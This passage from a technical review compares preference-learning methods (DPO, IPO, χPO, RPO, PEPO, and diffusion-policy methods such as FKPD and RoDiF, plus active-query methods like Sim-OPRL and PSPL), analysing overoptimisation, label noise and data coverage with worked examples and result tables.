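*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) stresses that the target is also relative to the reference policy. If the reference policy produces the losing response 1,000 times as often as the winning one, a perfect fit at β = 0.1 still leaves the losing response about seven times as likely.

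*Oracle-Robust Online Alignment for Large Language Models* (Li, Gaur and Aggarwal, 2026) reaches a different cap by assuming that the preference probabilities may be wrong by up to ρ. For a pair whose comparisons all favour the same response, the worst case adds ρβ|h| to the loss, which puts the optimum at βh = log((1 − ρ)/ρ). With ρ = 0.05 this is 2.9, the same cap that STAR gets by softening its labels.

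### The response that nobody compared

IPO sets a finite target for the gap between two compared responses, but this does nothing about responses outside the data. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) therefore goes too far in crediting IPO's bounded preferences with resolving DPO's overoptimisation.

*Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with a third response, C, which is the worst of the three. The reference policy gives A and B 45% of the time each and C 10%, and the data are a single comparison, in which A beat B. The DPO loss depends only on the ratio of A's probability to B's. Any policy that sometimes gives A and never gives B therefore minimises the loss, even if half its answers are C.

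IPO has the same gap. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) notes that it controls the ratio between two responses' probabilities but not how far each one moves from the reference. At β = 0.1, a policy that produces A 1.48% of the time, B 0.01% and C 98.51% has an IPO loss of zero. Gradient training from a sensible starting point would not normally end there, but a network that shares weights between responses can change C's probability a lot while fitting A and B.

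### A steeper penalty on rare responses

Huang and colleagues, who argue that the KL penalty is too weak, add a chi-squared penalty to it. Their method, χ²-preference optimisation (χPO), changes one line of DPO. They keep the KL term because a chi-squared penalty alone can push a response's probability to exactly zero, and the reward then no longer follows from the policy. With both penalties, and z = π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x), the reward is

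r = β(z + log z) + a term that is the same for every response.

χPO replaces the log z in DPO with z + log z, where z is the ratio of a response's probability under the trained policy to its probability under the reference policy. χPO also clips the reward gap at plus or minus twice the largest possible reward, so a pair whose comparisons all favour the same response can't keep pushing the other response's probability down forever.

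The extra z penalises large increases in a response's probability. Suppose one response should have a reward 1 higher than another, and the other stays at its reference probability. At β = 0.1, DPO multiplies the first response's probability by about 22,000, while χPO multiplies it by about 8.8.

Huang and colleagues illustrate the benefit with four responses and n comparisons. For n = 100, the reference policy gives A 50% of the time, D 49%, and B and C 0.5% each. A has a reward of 0.5 and D has 0. The learner knows that one of B and C has a reward of 1 and the other has 0, but not which. About 13% of the time, no comparison includes B or C, so the learner can only guess which is better.

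Suppose it wrongly guesses C. At β = 0.1, DPO gives C 60% of the time and A 40%, which loses 0.30 compared with always giving A. χPO gives C 3% of the time and A 93%, and loses 0.03. A larger β helps DPO, but the best value here, about 0.22, still loses 0.08. DPO at β = 0.1 also lowers the probability of A from 50% to 40%, although A is the best response in the data. Researchers have often seen DPO lower the probabilities of preferred and rejected responses together, and Huang and colleagues suggest that this kind of extrapolation is one cause.

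For any target policy, χPO's shortfall in true reward is at most of order

V · e^(2R) · √(C · log(size of the policy class/δ) / n),

where R is the largest reward, V limits the implicit reward gap between any two responses, and C is the target policy's average of π/π_ref. If the target always gives a response that the reference gives 10% of the time, C is 10. The proof compares two rates of growth. As a policy moves away from the reference, the possible reward error grows with the square root of the chi-squared divergence, while the penalty grows with the divergence itself and eventually outweighs it. The best β balances the remaining error against the cost of penalising good policies, and it shrinks as 1/√n, so here theory does say how to relax the penalty as comparisons accumulate.

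That choice of β requires knowing C. If C is unknown, the number of comparisons needed grows with C² instead of C. *SquareχPO* (2025) extends the method to noisy and privacy-protected labels and likewise attributes the pessimism to the extra z.

### Imitation as an adversary

Liu, Lu and colleagues start from an adversary who chooses a reward that fits the comparisons but makes the policy look bad. The policy solves

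maximise over π: minimum over r of η · [E_π(r) − E_base(r) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)] + loss(r).

Here loss(r) measures how badly r fits the comparisons, η sets the adversary's strength, and E_base is the average over a baseline distribution of responses. This is close to the penalised version of FREEHAND.

The adversary disappears after some algebra. If the order of the maximum and minimum can be swapped, each r has a known best policy, for which E_π(r) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) equals β log Z. Substituting DPO's formula for r into E_base(r) cancels log Z and turns the whole bracket into −β · E_base[log(π/π_ref)]. What remains is

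minimise over π: DPO loss − ηβ · E_base[log π(y|x)].

The second term is the standard loss for imitating the baseline's responses, so the method, Regularized Preference Optimization (RPO), is DPO plus supervised fine-tuning, a combination practitioners were already using. Liu and colleagues add that β only scales the gradient from each comparison, while imitation also changes the gradient's direction.

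The optimum depends heavily on the choice of baseline. If the baseline is the preferred response, the optimum in the example with A, B and C is 100% A. This eliminates C, but it also means trusting a single vote completely. If the baseline is the reference policy, and β and η are both 1, the optimum is 69% A, 21% B and 10% C. The reference policy acts like a prior, which keeps the log-ratio finite and leaves C's probability unchanged.

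RPO's shortfall is at most of order C²/√n, where C measures how well the data cover the target policy relative to the baseline. Huang and colleagues object that the swap requires a convexity condition that language models do not meet, and prove that the guarantee fails without it. In their four-response example, the policies for the two possible rewards are mirror images. With the reference policy as baseline, both have the same imitation loss, so RPO cannot distinguish between them. An average of the two rewards would lead to the safe choice, A, but the learner's class does not contain that average.

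### Pessimism from disagreement between policies

χPO assumes that the reference policy produced the data, and RPO assumes a baseline that the data cover well. Developers often train on public datasets that satisfy neither assumption. UltraFeedback, for example, contains responses from a pool of models including GPT-4, whose probabilities are not public. In February 2026, Barla, Nevali and colleagues proposed a method that does not need them, in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*. Pessimistic Ensemble based Preference Optimization (PEPO) works as follows:

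1. Split the comparisons into L equal subsets that do not overlap.
2. For each subset, train a separate LoRA adapter on the same frozen model, with the loss −log σ(βh + λ).
3. Give each response the lowest probability that any of the L policies gives it, then rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1.

The shift λ lowers the reward gap inferred from a given record of wins and losses. In the theory, λ varies between pairs so that a response with w wins in N comparisons has an estimated win rate of w/(N + 2). A uniform prior would give (w + 1)/(N + 2). PEPO therefore adds two losses to the record, whereas the prior adds a win and a loss. After one comparison, the winner's estimated win rate is 1/3 under PEPO and 2/3 under the prior.

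In the experiments, however, λ is 0.1 for every pair, and Barla and colleagues found that changing it made little difference. With a constant λ, a unanimous pair still has no finite optimum, so protection against a lucky vote has to come mainly from step 3. If A beat B once, only one policy was trained on that result. The others still give A roughly its reference probability, so the win does little to raise A's minimum across the policies, while B's minimum falls.

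The next table shows a case with L = 2, in which C won its only comparison and only policy 1 saw it.

| Response | Policy 1 | Policy 2 | Lower of the two | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 60% | 40% | 67% |
| B | 10% | 30% | 10% | 17% |
| C | 50% | 10% | 10% | 17% |

Averaging the two policies would give C 30% of the time. (The full method also shifts each policy's log-ratios by a constant for each prompt, to put the implicit rewards on a common level.)

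Rescaling requires a sum over all responses, which is impossible for text, so PEPO can use *rejection sampling* instead. It draws a response from policy 1 and keeps it with probability equal to the minimum divided by policy 1's probability. In the table, it always keeps A and B but keeps C only 20% of the time. Overall, it keeps 60% of draws, and it needs more draws when the policies disagree more. A faster version applies the minimum to each next token, so the sum is only over the vocabulary.

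The stated guarantee is a shortfall of at most order

√(C · e^R · X · M² / N),

ignoring logarithms, where N is now the total number of comparisons, X is the number of prompts, M the number of possible responses, and C measures how well the data cover the target policy, whoever produced them. When β is large, a second bound falls as 1/N. Both apply only to problems small enough to list every response, since M is astronomically large for text.

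The theory also requires L, the number of policies, to be about 3.5 · log(X · M²/δ). That is 59 policies for X = 1 prompt, M = 1,000 responses and 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), but the experiments use two to four. With three policies, the bound behind the theorem allows up to a 42% chance of overestimating any given pair.

The proof also seems to have a gap. It applies w/(N + 2) to both orders of a pair, so if A and B have each won 5 of their 10 comparisons, it gives each a 5/12 chance of beating the other. No single policy can satisfy both, because the two chances must add up to 1.

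Disagreement among the policies is also not always a reliable sign of missing data. In the earlier example, the reference policy gives A 45%, B 45% and C 10%. If A beat B in one subset of the data and B beat A in the other, one policy might give A 97%, B 1% and C 2%, and the other might give A 1%, B 97% and C 2%. The minimums are 1%, 1% and 2%, so after rescaling, C gets 50%, although nobody has judged it. In a real network, training on A and B would also affect C's probability, perhaps differently in each policy. But all the policies share one pretrained model, and Eisenstein and colleagues found that the members of such ensembles share many errors.

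### What each method assumes and costs

| Method | What the data must cover | Comparisons needed grow with | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | every policy that training could produce | the worst coverage of any policy | none |
| χPO | a good policy, with data from the reference policy | C with the ideal β, otherwise C² | almost none |
| RPO | a good policy and a known baseline | C⁴, in its own measure of coverage | an imitation loss |
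| PEPO | a good policy, with data from any source | C · M² | L adapters, and L policies at every step of generation |

The coverage measures differ, so the powers of C are only roughly comparable. All the guarantees for the pessimistic methods also assume Bradley–Terry preferences.

PEPO needs modest resources to train, since each adapter adds about 0.5–1.5% to the model's parameters. Training four adapters in parallel on four GPUs cut the time for an epoch (one pass through the data) from 3.61 hours to 0.90 for an 8-billion-parameter model, with about the same total GPU time.

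Generating answers with PEPO takes more compute. On one A100 GPU, producing and scoring answers to 805 prompts took about 1.25 hours with the token version and about 80 hours with rejection sampling, because the policies disagreed more as training went on. PEPO also leaves the developer with several adapters and a sampling rule, whereas χPO and RPO each produce one ordinary model that can be trained further.

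### How large the gains are

Huang and colleagues tested χPO on Reddit summaries with a 1-billion-parameter model. GPT-4o judged the results against a baseline, and the win rates are averages over three runs.

| β | Epochs | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
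| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

The first row is the usual setting for DPO, and the gap there is well within the margin of error. χPO's large gains over DPO appear when training runs too long or β is too small, so a developer who has already tuned DPO well should expect little improvement. χPO is still useful because tuning is hard. Barla and colleagues found that stopping DPO at its lowest held-out loss did not give the checkpoint with the highest win rate.

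The evidence for the other early remedies is limited. Azar and colleagues tested IPO only on problems with three or four actions. Liu, Lu and colleagues report that RPO beat DPO on two chat models of about 7 billion parameters, including on the standard benchmarks MT-Bench and AlpacaEval 2.0, and that the probability of the preferred responses fell less with RPO.

PEPO's results suggest larger gains when the data come from other models. Barla and colleagues trained on UltraFeedback and used Llama-3-70B to compare each method's answers with those of the starting model. At each method's best epoch, the win rates were:

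| Starting model | PEPO | χPO | DPO + imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8B | 76.1% | 70.7% | 69.7% |
| Mistral, 7B | 87.2% | 82.8% | 72.4% |

DPO's win rate rose for a few epochs and then dropped sharply, while PEPO's levelled off once L was two or three, depending on the model. PEPO also worked on a 34-billion-parameter model.

PEPO leads χPO by 5.4 and 4.4 points, about two and a half standard errors each. Those errors reflect variation between prompts, not between training runs, and every experiment used a single random seed. Choosing the best epoch on the test benchmark also hides any difference between methods in how easily a developer could find that epoch. The imitation baseline copied rejected responses as well as preferred ones, with a small weight, so it may understate what RPO can do.

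A small simulation supports the explanation that χPO does worse when the data don't come from the reference policy. The simulation had three actions, and the best one made up 93% of the data. When the reference policy matched the data, χPO and PEPO both beat DPO. When the reference policy chose the best action only 0.025% of the time, χPO treated that action's high estimated reward as unreliable and chose a worse one, while PEPO still found it. The language-model experiments do not isolate this cause, since an ensemble might help even when the reference policy generated the data. Repeating them on responses sampled from the starting model would show how much of PEPO's lead remains.

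## Robot diffusion policies: a prior and regularisation on the policy itself

DPO needs the probability of each response under the policy. A language model can compute this token by token, but robots often use *diffusion policies*, for which it is very hard to compute. Preference training for these policies needs a substitute for this probability and some protection against scarce or unreliable comparisons.

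### Actions made by removing noise

A diffusion policy starts from random noise and removes a little at a time until an action, or a short sequence of actions, remains. It learns this by predicting the noise added to recorded actions during training. If the recordings pass an obstacle sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right, the policy can learn both routes, whereas a policy with a single normal distribution might average them and hit the obstacle. But infinitely many noise paths can end in the same action, and the action's probability is an integral over all of them. For imitation, a lower bound on the log-probability is enough, because raising the bound eventually forces the probability up. DPO also has to lower the probability of the rejected action, and lowering the bound does not guarantee that the probability falls. *Aligning Diffusion Behaviors with Q-functions for Efficient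 Continuous Control* (2024) therefore concludes that DPO and similar methods cannot be applied to diffusion policies as they stand.

### Judging actions by regret

Summed rewards can be a poor model of how people compare robot segments. *RoDiF* (Vatsa, Xie and Jin, 2026) gives the example of a robot that earns a reward only when it reaches a goal. If the robot moves towards the goal in one segment and away from it in another, but reaches it in neither, both segments have a total reward of zero. Bradley–Terry then predicts a 50% win rate, although most people would prefer the first.

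*Regret* measures how much worse an action is than the best one available. Suppose reaching the goal is worth 1, and each step needed to get there reduces that value by 10%. A position five steps from the goal is then worth 0.9⁵, or 0.59. A step towards the goal has no regret. A step away makes the whole trip seven steps long and lowers the value to 0.9⁷, or 0.48, so its regret is 0.11.

Regret also suits training the policy directly. If the ideal policy maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness with weight ρ, and regret includes that bonus, then an action's regret is −ρ times its log-probability under that policy. This expression has no normalising constant, so two segments can be compared even if they pass through different states. In ordinary DPO, the constant cancels only because both responses answer the same prompt.

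### A Beta prior when user groups disagree

Diff-UAPA, an algorithm by Miao et al., combines regret-based preferences with an informative Beta prior. It trains the diffusion policy directly on a MAP objective (likelihood times prior), without the reward model that UA-PbRL uses. The comparisons come from user groups with different backgrounds, and the policy adapts to one group after another.

An example shows why a prior could help here. Suppose that one way of handing over a cup wins 80 of its 100 comparisons in the first group, all against average alternatives. The second group has compared it only twice, and it lost both times. A fit to the second group alone would put its chance of winning at zero. If the prior carries over the first group's record and adds one fictitious win and one fictitious loss, the handover's estimated chance of beating an average alternative is 81/104, or 78%.

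If the second group goes on to make 100 comparisons and the handover wins only 20, the estimate becomes 50%, whichever group came first. The drawback of this stability is that 50% describes neither group, so a robot that can identify which group it is serving would do better to learn separate preferences.

Miao et al. report robust results on simulated and real-world robot tasks with varied preferences. A MAP objective uses the peak of the posterior but not its width, so by itself it adds no pessimism.

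### Imitation as a penalty

Shan, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *Forward KL Regularized Preference Optimization for Aligning Diffusion Policies*, protect the policy with unlabelled data instead. Their method, FKPD, first trains a diffusion policy to imitate everything in a dataset, good and bad. It then trains on comparisons, using the error in predicting the added noise as a stand-in for probability. A lower error on a segment means that the policy is more likely to produce it. Before a final adjustment, the loss is

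−log σ(ρ · [error(loser) − error(winner)]) + μ · (average error on the dataset).

The second term comes from the *forward* KL divergence, KL(π_ref ‖ π), which averages log(π_ref/π) over the reference policy's actions. Only the −log π part depends on the new policy, so minimising the divergence is ordinary imitation. FKPD is therefore close to RPO, which combines DPO and imitation, with the whole dataset as the baseline.

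The substitute for probability is approximate. *DPDP* (2026) notes that a diffusion preference loss of this general type is an upper bound on the exact loss, and that the two have the same minimum only in an idealised case.

### Forward and reverse KL with two routes

Suppose a robot can pass an obstacle on the left or the right, but will hit it if it goes down the middle. The table compares two policies with the data.

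| | Left | Middle | Right | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 49.95% | 0.1% | 49.95% | 0 | 0 |
| Nearly always right | 0.1% | 0.1% | 99.8% | 0.68 | 2.76 |
| Often through the middle | 25% | 50% | 25% | 2.76 | 0.69 |

Reverse KL, the usual penalty in RLHF, is larger for the policy that goes through the middle, while forward KL is larger for the one that drops a route. Forward KL therefore preserves variety well, but in theory it protects less well than reverse KL against unfamiliar actions.

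The same weakness appears when rewards are added. Suppose the estimated rewards are 0 for left, 1 for right and, by mistake, 2 for the middle. With a penalty coefficient of 1, the best policy hits the obstacle 0.4% of the time under reverse KL and 25% of the time under forward KL. The best policy under forward KL is π = π_ref/(c − r), where r is the estimated reward and c makes the probabilities add up to 1.

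Yet Shan and colleagues find forward KL much better at avoiding unfamiliar actions. In a two-dimensional toy problem, the model trained with reverse KL produced many high-reward points far from the data, while the forward-KL model mostly stayed close. They also compared the two penalties on robot tasks, and the next table gives the percentage change from the imitation policy in success rate (first three tasks) or total reward (last three).

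| Task | Forward KL | Reverse KL | No penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Door Open | +40.0 | +21.7 | −42.1 |
| Drawer Open | +47.2 | +6.9 | −73.7 |
| Button Press | +58.6 | +60.9 | −100.0 |
| Walker | +75.4 | −88.7 | −95.1 |
| Hopper | +64.8 | −33.9 | −98.4 |
| HalfCheetah | +14.9 | −45.3 | −100.6 |

The way each penalty enters the loss explains the result. In the reverse-KL version, the reference policy's errors are fixed numbers inside the sigmoid. They change the target for the gap between the policy's errors on the winner and the loser, but nothing stops both errors from rising together. The same weakness lets DPO move probability to responses nobody compared. Shan and colleagues observed this on Drawer Open and Walker, where the policy ranked winners above losers increasingly reliably while both became less likely. FKPD's extra term directly holds down the policy's error on the dataset, which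 keeps the data likely and leaves less probability for anything else.

So the experiments support adding an explicit imitation loss, but are weak evidence about the two divergences. Shan and colleagues also list tuned settings only for FKPD, so some of the gap could come from tuning.

### How much FKPD learns from the losers

In the final version of the loss, Shan and colleagues move the imitation term inside the sigmoid, mainly to make μ easier to choose. This changes the method more than they suggest. They set ρ to 500, and the errors they plot are all at least 0.1 for Walker and 0.2 for Drawer Open. With their values of μ, the imitation term alone therefore contributes about 100 or more to the sigmoid's argument. The log-sigmoid is practically a straight line there, so the loss is proportional to

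error(winner) − error(loser) + μ · (average error).

If the labelled segments are typical of the dataset, the average error is halfway between the winners' and the losers', and the expression becomes

(1 + μ/2) · error(winner) − (1 − μ/2) · error(loser).

At μ = 1, the setting for five of the six MetaWorld tasks below, FKPD imitates winners with a weight of 1.5 and moves away from losers with a weight of 0.5. At μ = 2, the setting for all the D4RL tasks, the losers cancel out and only imitation of the winners remains. (The paper prints a plain sigmoid in the final loss, which would be almost flat in this range, so the logarithm is probably missing by mistake.)

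A diffusion policy that only imitates the winning segments would therefore be an informative control. The supervised fine-tuning (SFT) baseline imitates winners, but Shan and colleagues do not say that it uses a diffusion policy.

### MetaWorld and D4RL results

MetaWorld is a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, such as opening a drawer. For each task, an agent that succeeded about half the time supplied 2,500 episodes. Another trained agent estimated the regret of 64-step segments, and these estimates determined the preferred segment in every comparison. One dataset compared 2,500 segments in all possible pairs, giving about 3.1 million comparisons. The other used each of 20,000 segments in only one comparison, giving 10,000 comparisons.

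Each row of the table averages scores over six tasks. P-IQL fits a reward model and then a policy, while CPL trains a Gaussian policy directly on comparisons. MetaWorld scores are success rates in percent, and D4RL scores are normalised rewards on walking and running tasks.

| Data | SFT | P-IQL | CPL | FKPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaWorld, all pairs | 51.3 | 56.2 | 66.6 | 70.7 |
| MetaWorld, one comparison per segment | 51.4 | 63.1 | 67.9 | 71.3 |
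| D4RL | 54.3 | 76.7 | 78.0 | 83.1 |

FKPD has the highest average in every row, but its lead is uneven. It was best on four of the six tasks with each MetaWorld dataset. Shan and colleagues write that it beat CPL on five of six D4RL tasks, but their table shows it ahead on four. On two further D4RL tasks, where a robot hand manipulates a pen, CPL scored 76 and 75 and FKPD scored 53 and 57. FKPD's diffusion policy may account for part of its lead over CPL, and on the D4RL walking and running tasks it also used a critic to filter out poor actions.

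The second MetaWorld dataset is a good test of how FKPD handles scarce comparisons, because each segment appears in only one. FKPD did as well on it as with 300 times as many comparisons. The network carries information between similar segments, and the imitation term works however few comparisons there are. But μ does not shrink as comparisons accumulate, and the imitation term also preserves bad behaviour in the data. On Door Open, the success rate was 84% at μ = 1, 78% at 0.75 and 77% at 1.25.

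### Wrong labels and scarce labels

The labels in those tests contained no human errors. A prior does little to fix wrong labels, which are a different problem from scarce ones. Suppose a trajectory truly beats an average one 90% of the time, but people press the wrong button in 20% of comparisons. Its observed win rate will be about 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2, or 74%. With a uniform prior, the estimate would be about 70% after ten comparisons, and with more data it would settle at 74% rather than the true 90%.

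Random labelling errors at a rate below 50% shrink the gaps between trajectories without changing their true order. The main danger is that a flexible policy fits individual mistakes. DPO's loss encourages this because the penalty for contradicting a label has no upper limit. *α-DPO* makes a similar argument for diffusion models. It attributes DPO's sensitivity to mislabelled pairs to minimising a forward KL divergence, which pushes the model to cover every label.

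RoDiF limits the influence of each label. It also avoids the difficult integral over intermediate noise-removal steps by treating the whole chain of steps as a single action. Each step draws from a normal distribution with a known density, so the chain's density is the product of the steps' densities. The method therefore needs a record of the intermediate steps, which recordings of human demonstrations would not contain.

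Each label then becomes a vote, σ(gap), where the gap is the policy's implicit preference for the labelled winner. RoDiF adds up the votes and, with its temperature set to 1, minimises

−log σ(total votes − (1 − γ) · number of labels),

where γ is an upper estimate of the share of wrong labels. Suppose the policy gives a labelled winner only a 1% chance of winning. DPO pulls towards that label with a weight of 0.99, but the slope of RoDiF's vote is at most 0.01 × 0.99, about a hundredth as much. The policy can therefore ignore a label that it strongly contradicts.

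Vatsa and colleagues prove that the correct policy is among those that satisfy enough labels, provided γ is at least the true error rate. Training may still find a different policy in that set. If 20 of 100 labels are wrong and γ = 0.2, the correct policy satisfies 80 labels, but so does a policy that satisfies 60 correct labels and all 20 wrong ones.

RoDiF also has no special protection against scarcity. Like DPO, it has no finite optimum for a single comparison.

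### Up to 30% corrupted labels

Vatsa and colleagues tested RoDiF on five simulated manipulation tasks. For each task, they chose a preferred style, such as passing an obstacle on the left, and flipped a share of the labels at random. The table shows how often the policy followed the preferred style.

| Task | Before | No wrong labels | 20% wrong | 30% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid | 20% | 88% | 86% | 84% |
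| Pushing | 20% | 68% | 75% | 66% |
| Sorting | 23% | 38% | 34% | 33% |
| Aligning | 82% | 90% | 89% | 86% |
| Stacking | 26% | 52% | 43% | 41% |

Ordinary DPO with the same diffusion set-up did about as well when all the labels were correct, but it got worse faster as errors increased. On Avoid, IPO followed the preferred style 63%, 47% and 58% of the time at the three error rates, so a finite target for each pair was not enough protection against label errors. Steering the style mostly did not reduce task success, though on Pushing the success rate fell from 58% to between 53% and 56%. On Aligning, the robot completed the task only 5% of the time before training and at most 12% after.

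For Avoid and Pushing, the researchers chose γ using the true error rate. For the other three tasks they fixed γ at 0.45, and the preferred style became only 4 to 11 points less common as errors rose from 0% to 30%. The fixed-γ results are the better guide to practice, because a developer would not normally know the true error rate. On Avoid with 20% wrong labels, RoDiF worked only when γ matched or slightly exceeded the true rate, and γ = 0.8 was too cautious.

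Vatsa and colleagues paired every preferred trajectory with every non-preferred one, which also made wrong labels easier to outvote. With 20 of each and 30% of labels flipped, a preferred trajectory has less than a 2% chance of losing most of its 20 comparisons. If it appeared only once, it would have a 30% chance of losing, and RoDiF could correct the mistake only by learning from similar trajectories. Data with one comparison per trajectory would need protection against both problems, for example RoDiF's bounded votes together with FKPD's imitation term.

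When user groups disagree, each label is right for the person who gave it. If 30% of users prefer the robot to pass on the right, RoDiF with γ = 0.45 can discard all their votes as errors. A shared prior would count those votes but still produce one policy for everyone.

Real robots may add problems that flipped labels in a simulator do not capture. *Preference Aligned Visuomotor Diffusion Policies* (2026) tested preference training on real cloth-folding tasks and found that it matched users' preferred behaviour better than ordinary diffusion policies did, with fewer demonstrations. This is encouraging for cases where data is scarce, but a test of wrong labels would need people's actual mistakes, which probably occur mostly on difficult comparisons rather than at random.

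## Pessimistic policies with optimistic queries: spending new comparisons well

The methods so far mostly work with a fixed set of comparisons. New comparisons reduce epistemic uncertainty, but pessimism alone never does. If a policy avoids a behaviour because few people have judged it, the behaviour remains rarely judged. A learner that can request more comparisons should therefore request some that include behaviours its policy avoids.

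Suppose three behaviours have these estimates:

| Behaviour | Estimated reward | Standard deviation | Estimate − 1 SD | Estimate + 1 SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| B | 0.8 | 1.0 | −0.2 | 1.8 |
| C | −3.0 | 1.0 | −4.0 | −2.0 |

A pessimistic policy picks A. The next question should be about B, which could easily turn out better than A. C is just as uncertain as B, but an answer about C would almost never change the policy. Good questions are therefore *optimistic*, meaning they are about behaviour that could plausibly have a high reward, not just an uncertain one. If B turns out to be bad, having someone watch a clip of it usually does much less harm than having the policy choose it.

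### Asking about simulated trajectories

In *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Pace, Schölkopf and colleagues (2024) study a learner that has a fixed set of trajectories without rewards and cannot act in the environment, but can query an expert for comparisons. One of their examples is intensive care, where experimenting on patients would be dangerous but clinicians could compare courses of treatment.

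An earlier method from Shin and colleagues, OPRL, asks about pairs of trajectories from the dataset, chosen either at random or because the reward models disagree about them. Pace and colleagues' method, Sim-OPRL, asks about simulated trajectories instead:

1. Train five models of the environment's dynamics on the dataset.
2. Train five reward models on the comparisons collected so far.
3. For each reward model, find the policy that earns the most in simulation, after a penalty wherever the dynamics models disagree.
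4. Simulate trajectories from these policies, and ask about the pair from two different policies on which the reward models disagree most.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the budget for comparisons runs out.
6. Train the final policy on the average reward minus λ_R times the reward models' disagreement and λ_T times the dynamics models' disagreement.

Disagreement about rewards makes a trajectory more likely to be queried in step 4 and makes the policy less likely to follow it in step 6. Disagreement about dynamics counts against a trajectory in both steps, because comparisons cannot reduce it. A clinician's preference between two simulated trajectories doesn't show whether either could really happen.

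Step 3 rules out behaviours like C. Every candidate policy is optimal under some plausible reward, so the answers help to choose between policies that might be optimal. By contrast, OPRL can use questions to find out which of two bad trajectories is worse.

### How many comparisons it needs

With probability at least 1 − δ, the theorem for Sim-OPRL limits the final policy's loss to

ε_model + (2/γ) · √(c · log(size of the reward class / δ) / n),

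where n is the number of comparisons, c is a constant, and γ is, as in Zhu and colleagues' bound, the smallest possible value of p(1 − p). The first term, ε_model, is the loss due to errors in the dynamics model. It depends on how well the dataset covers the optimal policy, and no number of comparisons reduces it.

For OPRL, the second term has an extra factor that measures how well the dataset's pairs cover the optimal policy's trajectories. This factor can be very large, as in Zhan and colleagues' results on whole trajectories. Sim-OPRL avoids this factor by generating the trajectories it needs compared.

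To reach a target loss ε, the number of comparisons must grow in proportion to

log(1/δ) / (ε − ε_model)².

If the target loss is 20 and errors in the dynamics model account for 15, comparisons have to bring the remaining loss down to 5. With a better dynamics model that accounts for only 10, the remaining loss can be 10, which takes a quarter as many comparisons. More unlabelled trajectories can therefore save expert time by improving the dynamics model.

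The proof seems to leave out a factor. It shows that each plausible reward function has a small average error over the compared pairs, then uses the same bound for the average of the largest error that any of these functions makes on each pair. For a linear reward with d weights, the second average can be about √d times the first. The proof also assumes that all the comparisons came from the two policies that are currently most uncertain, although those policies change as answers arrive.

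### Sim-OPRL against questions about the dataset

The next table shows how many comparisons each method needed, averaged over six runs, to get within 20 points of the optimal policy on a scale from 0 to 100. The last column shows an online method, which has an advantage because it tries out trajectories in the real environment.

| Task | OPRL, random pairs | OPRL, uncertain pairs | Sim-OPRL | Online method |
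|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star (a five-state example) | 32 | 30 | 4 | 4 |
| Gridworld | 105 | 66 | 49 | 32 |
| Four rooms | 92 | 53 | 41 | 25 |
| HalfCheetah, random data | 108 | 71 | 50 | 36 |
| Sepsis treatment | not reached | 642 | 225 | 75 |

On the three middle tasks, Sim-OPRL needed 23–30% fewer comparisons than OPRL on uncertain pairs, and on the sepsis simulator it needed 65% fewer. The Star task shows most clearly why simulation helps. Every trajectory in its dataset passes through a state with a negative reward, so that reward largely cancels when people compare two trajectories. Sim-OPRL can simulate a trajectory that avoids the state and query people about it directly.

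Part of Sim-OPRL's lead may come from having more pairs to choose from. For each question, OPRL picked the most uncertain of 45 pairs, while Sim-OPRL simulated ten trajectories from each of five policies, which allows up to 1,000 pairs.

The environment's true reward also supplied the answer to every query. A script can score any simulated trajectory, however odd, but a clinician may not know how to judge a simulated patient whose blood pressure changes in an impossible way. A practical advantage of simulated patients is that experts can judge them without seeing confidential records.

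On the Star task, performance dropped when Pace and colleagues removed pessimism from either the final policy or the simulations, and when they chose questions without optimism. The first test removed the penalties for reward and dynamics uncertainty together. The dynamics penalty may account for most of the effect, because the Star dataset leaves it unclear how to reach one of the states. It also had a larger weight, 0.5 compared with 0.1 for the reward penalty. The test is therefore weak evidence that pessimism about rewards in particular helps.

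### Two samples from the posterior

Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback*, study a learner that starts with offline comparisons and can then act in the real environment for T rounds, with one new comparison per round. Only the final policy counts, so a bad trajectory along the way costs nothing. Their algorithm, Posterior Sampling for Preference Learning (PSPL), keeps one posterior over the reward's weights and another over the dynamics. In each round, it does the following:

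1. Draw two independent samples, each consisting of a reward function and a set of dynamics.
2. Compute the best policy for each sample.
3. Run each policy once and ask the rater which trajectory was better.
4. Update both posteriors.

This *top-two* rule explores without an explicit bonus for uncertainty. The learner tries a behaviour like B because it looks best in some samples, and rarely tries C because it almost never looks best. If A and B each have a 50% chance of being the best policy, half the rounds compare one with the other. When A's chance rises to 90%, only 18% of rounds compare them. In the other 82%, both trajectories come from the same policy, because the algorithm does not redraw when its two samples agree.

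The final policy is optimal for the MAP estimates, so PSPL relies on its prior and includes no pessimism. The exact posterior is too hard to compute for most problems, so a practical version approximates each sample by refitting the model to a random subset of the comparisons with a randomly shifted prior. This version returns the policy for one sample, which may be overly favourable.

### A prior built from someone else's comparisons

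Before the first round, PSPL updates its initial beliefs on the offline dataset. Its initial belief about the dynamics acts like the fictitious games in a Beta prior. If that belief counts as one visit to each of three possible next states, and the data contain eight visits to the first and none to the others, the estimated chance of moving to the first is 9/11, or 82%.

The update for the rewards depends on how much the learner trusts the rater. Agnihotri and colleagues describe a rater's competence with two numbers, here called b and k. The rater judges trajectories by personal weights, which equal the true weights plus normal errors with standard deviation 1/k. In the Bradley–Terry formula, b multiplies the gap between the two scores, as m does in Liu, Lu and Sun's model of raters.

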